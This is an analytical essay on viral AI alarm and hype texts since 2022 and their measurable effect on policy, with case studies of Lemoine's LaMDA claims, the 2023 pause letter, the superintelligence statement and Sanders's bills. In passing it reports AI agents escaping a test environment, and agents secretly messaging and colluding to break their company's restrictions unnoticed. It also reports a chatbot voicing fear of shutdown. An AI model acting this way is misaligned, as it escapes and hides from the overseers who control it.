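# Viral essays and open letters about AI since 2022, and what they did to policy

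## How a viral text can influence policy, and how to tell whether it did

Since 2022, a series of essays, open letters and social media threads about artificial intelligence (AI) has spread far beyond their authors' usual readers. A viral text is one that spreads in this way. Alarm texts mainly warn that AI threatens great harm, such as mass unemployment or human extinction. Hype texts mainly claim that AI will soon bring great power or benefit, such as victory over rival nations or abundance. Politicians have quoted some of these texts, and a few bills cite them.

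Whether the texts changed what governments did is a separate question. A law that passes three months after a famous essay may have been heavily influenced by it, or the sponsor may have written the bill a year earlier and never read the essay. Telling these cases apart requires an account of how a piece of writing can influence legislation and a rule for weighing each kind of evidence.

### From a post to a law

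A viral text influences policy through five steps, any of which can fail: people see the text, the press covers it, officials take it up, someone drafts a proposal, and a government or legislature decides whether to adopt the proposal.

Reach is the step with the most numbers, but they are the least reliable. Many viral texts spread on X, formerly Twitter, which shows a view count under each post. According to X's *About view counts*, anyone logged in who sees a post counts as a viewer, wherever on the site they see it. One person who looks on a laptop and then on a phone adds two views, and authors add views by looking at their own posts. X's developer documentation defines the underlying measure as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, whether or not the user read it. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out people who see the post embedded in a news article.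 If a post only links to a long essay on another site, its count doesn't show how many people opened the essay. Journalists easily confuse views with people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, first reports that a resignation post had more than 100 million views and later describes them as "over 100 million accounts". View counts can be used to rank posts roughly against each other, but not to estimate how many people read them.

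Press coverage reaches people who never saw the original, and it repeats the original's claims. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes an "availability cascade", in which a belief can grow more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a well-known mental shortcut. Those who know little about a risk also take other people's apparent belief as information, and those who privately doubt it keep quiet or go along to protect their reputations. Each person who expresses the belief makes the danger easier to call to mind, which leads more people to express it.

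Kuran and Sunstein use the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, as an example. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from preliminary tests on rodents that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer by the age of six. The television programme *60 Minutes* ran the story in front of an image of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and schools stopped serving apples at lunch. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but demand had collapsed by the time the agency first commented, and the manufacturer withdrew the product. No politician wanted to look careless about children's health. Kuran and Sunstein also cite two writers who maintained in 1998 that the scare had rested on solid science.

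That dissent is useful because the concept appeals to people who already think a danger is invented. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opens his essay *Availability Cascades* with H. L. Mencken's remark about imaginary hobgoblins, and calls the concept the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. But a cascade can spread a true belief as well as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein themselves write that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto long-neglected problems. So neither the fact that a warning spread by cascade nor the size of its audience shows whether it is true.

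A cascade can change an issue's salience, meaning how high it ranks among the things people say matter most. Salience differs from worry, because someone can be very worried about chemical waste and still rank it tenth on a list topped by wages and crime. A politician deciding how to spend a year will look at that list. Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with buried industrial waste, became a national story in 1978. In 1987 an EPA study found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, ahead of pesticides, acid rain and indoor air pollution. By Kuran and Sunstein's account, follow-up studies had meanwhile found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

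There is some experimental evidence on what catches officials' attention. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe a trial they ran in late 2021 with a non-partisan AI think tank. They sent about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, assigned at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Some gave expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the organisation. The researchers counted who clicked on the material, or signed up for or attended a webinar. The stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control email, and expert information did no better than the stories. The trial did not measure votes on bills, so it shows only that a vivid text is at no disadvantage to a technical report in getting legislators'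 attention.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues officials take up, not over what they decide. Signé (2026), in the Brookings Institution review *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises a test of this influence from Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. Public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress, but only when people were discussing AI's economic side. Talk about ethics had no such effect, even though policymakers' own interest in ethics was growing. A related study, *Looking through a policy window*, found that advocates of AI ethics had remarkable success in getting American policy circles to discuss social and ethical questions, but federal strategy took up their concerns only in part, as an addition to the usual goals of economic growth and geopolitical advantage.

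Crossing that gap takes a policy window, a term from the political scientist John Kingdon. In 1984 he described policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. A window is the short period when all three meet and a law becomes possible. Attention moves quickly, so the proposal often has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, most windows close before anyone can use them. A crisis does not guarantee that a window will open. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland showing that this depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to push for change.

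The crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996, which killed 230 people, opened a policy window. Rumours of terrorism spread, and a White House commission proposed new airport security measures 45 days after its creation. Within a month President Clinton had signed most of them into law, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, investigators had recovered about 95 percent of the wreckage and found nothing that pointed to a bomb or a missile. A policy window depends on attention, a proposal and political will, so it can open even when people are wrong about the danger.

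This suggests that a viral essay should have a better chance of leading to a law if it proposes a specific, workable measure or appears when a legislator already has one. An essay that only raises the alarm contributes to the problem stream, and someone else must propose the legislation.

### Three grades of evidence, and the rival causes

Evidence that a viral text influenced an official act comes in three grades. Influence is documented when an official document or statement names the viral text as a reason or source, such as a bill whose preamble cites an open letter or a speech in which a minister credits an essay. Influence is reported when participants or journalists say the text mattered but there is no official record of its influence. The third grade is timing only, when the official act came after the text and nothing else connects them.

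Even when a text's influence is documented, officials might have acted the same way without it. A legislator with a finished bill may cite a famous letter in the preamble because it looks good there. Reported influence needs more caution, because the people reporting it often have a stake. An author's friends like to hear that the essay influenced the law, and the law's opponents may like to say that it came from a panic. Timing alone is very weak evidence, because viral texts about AI tend to appear alongside other events that would lead officials to act anyway.

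Product launches are the most obvious other explanation for a policy change. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, ChatGPT was five months old, and officials who acted that summer could have been responding to his warning, to the chatbot or to both. Safety incidents cause the same problem. In July 2026, as Lichtenberg recounts, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models of the day) asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment. Both the letter and the escape could have contributed to any law that followed.

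Lobbying is harder to see than a viral essay because meetings with a senator's staff are usually not public, so the essay can easily get credit for the lobbying's effect on policy. Signé describes research by Khanal and colleagues, who argue that large technology companies now work on all three of Kingdon's streams at once by promoting some problems over others, presenting their own products as solutions, and spending money on lobbying and research.

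The last rival explanation is that the bill was already being drafted when the text was published. A reader can check this by comparing the text's publication date with the date someone introduced or first circulated the bill, not the date it took effect.

### Overstated claims and claims not yet due

Whether a viral text influenced policy is a separate question from whether it was accurate. A claim was overstated if it went beyond the evidence available at the time, or if it predicted something by a date and that date passed without it happening. A prediction whose date has not arrived cannot be judged yet. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. As of December 2026, that estimate is neither right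 nor wrong. But a claim that a particular chatbot has inner experience now, based on its conversation, can be tested against the evidence immediately.

The two tests can give different results. A claim that went beyond its evidence may later turn out to be true, but it was still overstated when made, and its author was lucky. A warning with no date can't be checked against one, so only the test of evidence applies to it. Classifying unexpired claims separately also matters for research on false alarms, which is about warnings that did not come true.

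### A worked case: Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

A small, early and nearly complete episode best shows the method. In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), Google's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory and hateful speech. He came to believe that it was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he sent senior executives a document with transcripts of his conversations. Two Google managers investigated and dismissed the claim, and on June 6 the company put him on paid leave. On June 11 he posted the transcript online, and the *Washington Post* published Tiku (2022), *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*.

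Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was a person and wanted Google to ask for its consent before running experiments on it. In the transcript, the model produced lines about a deep fear of being switched off, with comparisons to death. Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, made a weaker claim than the headlines did, writing that LaMDA's argument "at least deserves to be examined". He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and had then tried to prove it by experiment. When people pressed him for reasons, he answered that his opinions rested on his religious beliefs, a reply quoted in *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether language models can be conscious.

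The transcript was weak evidence for anyone who did not share those beliefs. Lemoine and a collaborator had combined several sessions into one and edited their own prompts for readability, though never the model's replies. His case was damaged more when Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. That may well be so, but it defeats his case, because if the replies follow the questioner's expectations, the ones he collected are evidence of his own expectations.

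Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that experts almost unanimously rejected the claim. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts" and pointed out that a model trained on human dialogue will naturally imitate it. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. The experts disagreed about who was to blame. Miles Brundage, who worked on governance at OpenAI, called the affair a wake-up call about how readily people confuse intelligence with consciousness, but did not think that his company's statements had added to the confusion. The linguist Emily Bender replied sarcastically, and she had some grounds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted that February that the large models of the day "may be slightly conscious".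 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two managers who dismissed Lemoine's claim, argued in the *Economist* the week of the affair that neural networks were striding toward consciousness.

Lemoine's claim went beyond the evidence, and still does. According to a June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, no AI system is yet a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. His post was a viral text, but it fits neither of the two main types because it didn't mainly warn of great harm or promise great benefit.

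Google treated the matter as a personnel issue. It cited breaches of its confidentiality policy and said that Lemoine had, among other things, tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. Lemoine disputed that detail and told reporters that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, 2022). Google fired him on July 22 (Reuters, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient*, 2022). In a statement to Engadget, it called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said that LaMDA had gone through 11 reviews (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

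Kahn suggests that the press cared so much partly because Google had already forced out the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. They left in 2020 and 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Another suspension in the same field was news almost regardless of what the engineer had said about machine minds.

Lemoine tried to prompt official action. He spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. He also said he gave documents to a US senator's office the day before his suspension, according to Deccan Herald's *Google sidelines engineer who claims its LaMDA AI is sentient*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Those documents concerned religious discrimination, so even this approach was only partly about sentience. The press accounts include no hearing, inquiry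 or bill that resulted from these contacts, though congressional files could contain something that reporters didn't see.

An Idaho law that denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence was not a response to the *Post* story, though it is the one law that looks like it. It took effect on July 1, 2022, less than three weeks after the story. But according to the Idaho Legislature's record of *House Bill 720* (2022), a committee introduced the bill on March 1, the House passed it 50 to 17 two days later, and the governor signed it on March 31, ten weeks before Lemoine went public. The same bill also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment.

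Other states came later. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an analysis of such measures, counts twelve states with bills since 2022 and four with laws: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. For every act after June 2022 the grade could be timing only, and the timing is poor. AI Frontiers' *It's too early to ban AI personhood* dates the acceleration in new bills to 2025, three years after the episode. The sponsors also gave their own reasons. Ohio's sponsor appealed to the doctrine that humans alone bear God's image. A legislator in Washington State was reacting to a city's vote to give a river legal rights, and the bill included AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto software, and that he told reporters of people trying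 to marry AI companions. Maynard also mentioned confusion about whether AI systems are sentient, which is the closest any of these sponsors came to Lemoine's subject. Much of the wording passed from state to state. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all use definitions copied from Utah's law, and a shared draft explains these identical clauses far better than a blog post does.

Writers on AI consciousness give the episode a modest place in the history of their subject. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, published that November, dates the public discussion of sentient language models to the *Post* story. Gorr opens *AI and Human Interaction*, an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, with Lemoine as an example and asks what such claims can teach. Neither piece credits him with a new argument or with changing what researchers believed.

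## The 2023 pause letter, the 2025 superintelligence statement and the bills that cite them

Lemoine acted alone, and his claim led to no official action. Nine months later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. In October 2025 the institute published the shorter and more drastic Statement on Superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both in a bill in March 2026, which shows that they reached a legislature. It is harder to say how much they influenced policy, because the bill had little chance of passing and its main provisions resemble neither text.

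### What the letter demanded, and who signed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling existing products, and most AI research could continue. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the targets as "a very small pool of actors".

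Developers were supposed to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It conceded that this would take longer than six months, so even a complete pause would have ended before most of the protections existed. The more modest "central hope" was that companies racing each other would stop and coordinate.

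The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on March 29, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The letter had leaked before its planned release, and people added false signatures for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying new signatures.

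Many signatories of the pause letter agreed with only part of it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories about their reasons for signing. Many sympathised with the call for a pause, but none had strong confidence that it was realistic, and very few had signed because they thought the letter might bring one about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

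Struckman and Kupiec interviewed only people who had signed, and their interviews can't show how common each motive was among 30,000 people. But the interviews do show that the signature count is a poor measure of support for the pause itself. Some people signed simply to raise the alarm, which the letter could do even if no laboratory paused. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn said that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded.

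### The critics and the institute's replies

Some of the angriest critics were researchers whom the institute had cited in support. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper behind the dispute between Google and its Ethical AI team. She told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

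Mitchell and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major then issued a joint statement, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through Gebru's DAIR Institute. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that the harms come from people and corporations deploying automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

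The institute answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported measures against both, including the EU's AI Act and the US government's framework for managing AI risks. It responded to the charge of hype by saying that AI systems could already compete with humans at many tasks. It assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that competes with the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would arrive sooner than many expected, but said it might be wrong.

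The institute has been closer to right than its critics about capability. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so, but in March 2023 few people outside the laboratories would have expected even someone with that interest to say it so soon. The critics also objected that talk of future dangers takes attention away from present ones. That objection is about which dangers get attention, so better models can't settle it.

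Mitchell also said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. With a gift of about €3.5 million in 2021, the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms. On March 9, 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date, he registered a rival company, xAI. These facts are a good reason to discount Musk's signature, but they give little reason to discount Bengio's or Russell's.

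Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning research team and the online-course company Coursera, attacked the letter from the opposite side. On Twitter, he called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that better models would help people in education and health care, and that there was no realistic way to stop every team from building larger ones without government intervention. He said it would be anti-competitive and bad innovation policy for governments to pause a technology they did not understand.

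The institute answered some of these objections. It said the pause would not affect existing products and would bind only the few developers able to train something larger than GPT-4. The institute and Ng disagreed less about enforcement than it seemed, because both thought governments might have to act, but the institute, unlike Ng, wanted them to. It also said six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

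The institute cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research after halting some experiments, as proof that a pause could work. The comparison is weak in the most important respect, because the biologists at Asilomar were mostly academics with little money at stake, while the AI laboratories were competing for customers and investment. The institute believed that the companies would welcome a pause and were held back only by competitive pressure. Even if that was so, the letter did nothing to remove that pressure, which was the obstacle to a pause.

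### Yudkowsky in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. On March 29 *TIME* published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In a passage that became notorious, he argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

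The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News read the line about everyone on Earth to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People laughed. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's existing work, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights published the previous October.

People often cited the exchange to show how far the argument about extinction had spread. It is weak evidence that the article influenced policy, because a reporter rather than an official brought it up, and the steps Jean-Pierre listed had begun before Yudkowsky wrote it. The exchange does show that a magazine article warning about AI could reach the White House briefing room in a day, though it drew laughter there.

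Yudkowsky treated human extinction as the obvious outcome but gave no date, so his claim can only be judged against the evidence available at the time. He had an argument about how hard it would be to control a much smarter mind, but no experimental tests of it, because no such mind existed. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Yudkowsky claimed more certainty than this evidence supported, though he could still be right.

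### No laboratory paused, and governments answered

No laboratory paused. In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's review after a year, Aguirre (2024) said of the companies that "if anything they have sped up". Aguirre was the institute's executive director and had every reason to report a success. Musk, the most famous signatory, announced xAI in July 2023, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

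In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that his company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. In the same answer he rejected the pause letter's framing of the problem and said that audits and safety tests mattered more than a pause. Nothing in his answer suggests that the letter had changed OpenAI's schedule, though his remark could be mistaken for compliance.

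That spring, senators brought up the letter mainly to argue against it. On April 19 Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, raised the pause at a hearing of an Armed Services subcommittee. He thought the greater risk was that the United States would stop while its competitors moved ahead. None of the three witnesses supported a pause. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, doubted that anyone could negotiate and verify an international one.

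At the hearing with Altman, held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, the psychologist Gary Marcus defended the spirit of the letter, which he had signed. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, answered that the rest of the world would not wait. The discussion then turned to licences, audits and a possible new agency. The letter set the agenda in a narrow sense, since it got a pause discussed on the Senate record, but the senators who took up the idea mostly rejected it.

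The friendliest official reply came from the European Parliament, where a dozen members working on the AI Act, including its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published their own open letter on April 17. They disagreed with the more alarmist statements in the institute's letter but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They did not endorse a pause, but they promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses) and asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to convene a world summit on AI.

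The legislators named the letter, so its influence on their statement is documented. The case that it influenced the rules is much weaker, because work on rules for general-purpose models began before the letter was public. The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no section on such models, but the member states' governments added one to their version in December 2022, and the Parliament's lead negotiators were circulating draft obligations in mid-March 2023. The Parliament adopted a fuller set that June.

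Under the final law, which entered into force in August 2024, providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The letter may have helped keep these rules in the draft during the negotiations, but it cannot have been the reason they were first proposed. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a much more likely reason.

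The institute's own lists of the letter's effects need the same sorting. In the letter's first week, the institute pointed to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which had used the letter to urge governments to apply its ethical framework for AI. An official body did use the letter, but UNESCO's members had adopted the framework in November 2021, and the letter only gave the agency an occasion to mention it. After six months, the institute listed a stronger EU draft, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. In the same press release, Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

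After a year, Aguirre added President Biden's executive order on AI, the British safety summit and the passage of the AI Act, without quite claiming that the letter had caused them. For most of them, the only evidence of a link is timing. From May 2023, officials also had a second warning to react to, the one-sentence statement on extinction, which Altman had signed (Goudarzi, 2023).

### The Statement on Superintelligence

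The Statement on Superintelligence, the institute's next major open letter on AI development, was much shorter. Published on October 22, 2025, it called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The institute used "superintelligence" to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

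The pause letter would have stopped work that a handful of companies were planning for the following months, and it set a minimum length for the stop. The Statement would forbid something that did not yet exist until its two conditions were met, and it did not specify who would decide that they had been. People could sign it without asking any company to cancel a project immediately, which probably helped the institute recruit people who agreed about little else. Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the 2023 letter, signed the Statement, as did Bengio and Wozniak. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Altman and the heads of the other leading laboratories did not sign.

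The AI Safety Newsletter soon counted over 50,000 signatories and called them a "bipartisan coalition". Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House after helping to write the Trump administration's AI plan, dismissed the Statement as vague, pleasant to sign and impossible to turn into policy. He had a point about definitions, as Sanders found when he later tried to turn it into policy. The superintelligence that the signatories wanted to forbid still looked remote to many people in October 2025. The same issue of the newsletter described a new test built from real freelance projects, of which the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5 percent.

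### The data centre bill

Five months later, a bill in Congress cited both texts. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him. Her House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is dated June 4 and contains the same findings.

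The bill opens with a two-part list of congressional findings. Ten entries record warnings or plans, nearly all from technology executives, and six record calls for regulation or a pause. One of the six names *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and quotes it at length, from its question about machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" to its demand that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause. The next entry reproduces the demand of the Statement on Superintelligence without giving the statement's title.

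Sanders names three of the pause letter's 30,000 signatories: Musk, Wozniak and Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest. For the Statement he credits Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", which leaves out Bannon and the royals. Sanders wanted to show that the industry's own leaders saw the danger. At the press conference he told reporters that the people who knew most about the dangers of AI had themselves called for a pause, and then presented his own proposal for one. Musk appears in the findings both as a signatory and as the head of the AI company he launched that same year.

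The provisions have little to do with either text. From the day of enactment, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and also other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it:

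- Federal officials would have to approve AI products as safe and effective before release.
- Workers would have to share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the communities affected could refuse them.

The United States would also stop exporting AI chips and related hardware to countries without comparable laws, probably almost all of them. Federal approval before release is in keeping with the pause letter, but neither the letter nor the Statement addresses utility bills or union labour. Both are about what the most advanced developers may build next, whereas a halt to construction would also block a data centre that ran only existing chatbots.

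Opposition to data centres explains the form of the bill much better. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities that had already enacted their own moratoriums and twelve states with proposals. Sanders's policy had local support, and he used the pause letter to add a second justification, the safety of humanity. His office also quoted the letter in the press release, so the bill's citation was deliberate.

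The Senate referred S. 4214 to its Commerce Committee. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026), and it had not become law by December 2026.

A citation in such a bill is weak evidence that the letter influenced policy. It proves that a senator's office knew the letter three years after its publication and expected its signatories' names to persuade people, but not that the bill would have been any different without it. Findings create no legal duties, and a sponsor who isn't close to a majority doesn't have to bargain over them, so Sanders could quote the letter in S. 4214 without conceding anything. If he had needed ten Republican votes, someone would have asked him to take out Musk's net worth, and perhaps the letter too. A quotation that survives that kind of negotiation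 is much stronger evidence, because someone has given up something else to keep it.

A bill that can't pass may still matter later, because introducing it takes little effort and leaves a proposal ready for the next policy window. By that standard, it matters more whether the Statement's demand became a proposal that someone could use.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Six months after the data centre bill, Sanders proposed something much closer to what the Statement calls for. On September 3, 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23.

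The proposed ban clearly resembles the Statement, but Sen. Bernie Sanders's office mentioned neither open letter in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The office justified the ban by describing how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models outran their safeguards, and accused all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

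Sanders had quoted the Statement's demand in March, so he knew about it, which is stronger evidence of its influence than timing alone. But he said the incidents and the companies' own words led him to the ban, and without them he might have kept his focus on data centres.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, has a permanent part and a temporary part. The permanent part bans two kinds of system. The first is superintelligence, defined as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second is any system with a "precursor characteristic". The bill lists six, including the ability to automate AI research, to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI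 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and later coverage of the text.

The temporary part is a pause on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Developers would then have to get a charter from the department, submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

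The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the model that the institute's 2023 letter set as its limit. A pause that starts at 10^25 would therefore begin slightly below that limit, which the leading companies had long since passed. The 10^25 figure probably did not come from the letter, since the EU had already written it into the AI Act.

The ban is also far broader than the Statement. The signatories wanted to forbid AI that beats all humans at essentially everything, until scientists and the public were satisfied. Sanders and Casar would permanently forbid AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say describes products already on sale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, makes this objection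 by quoting the sponsors, who said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Automating AI research is the first precursor characteristic on their list, and the ban would prohibit anyone from possessing a system that has even one.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the technology's potential for medicine. That fairly describes the pause, which has a threshold, but it doesn't answer the objection to the ban, because the list of characteristics applies to a system regardless of the computing power used to build it. Ball had predicted roughly this difficulty. Tens of thousands of people could agree to prohibit superintelligence while each had a different machine in mind, but the machines covered by a criminal statute have to be defined.

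Some people in the industry were willing to accept that. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporting statements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, and reports that other AI company employees signed on too. The politics were much less favourable. Republicans controlled Congress, and that week President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these dangers, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Both of Sanders's bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

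Casar has already started to narrow the ban. On November 5 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on November 11 he proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone for the next Congress, and thought it might attract Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the act he had introduced with Sanders. That act uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, so he will have to write a definition.

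## The extinction statement, Ian Hogarth's essay and the British government in 2023

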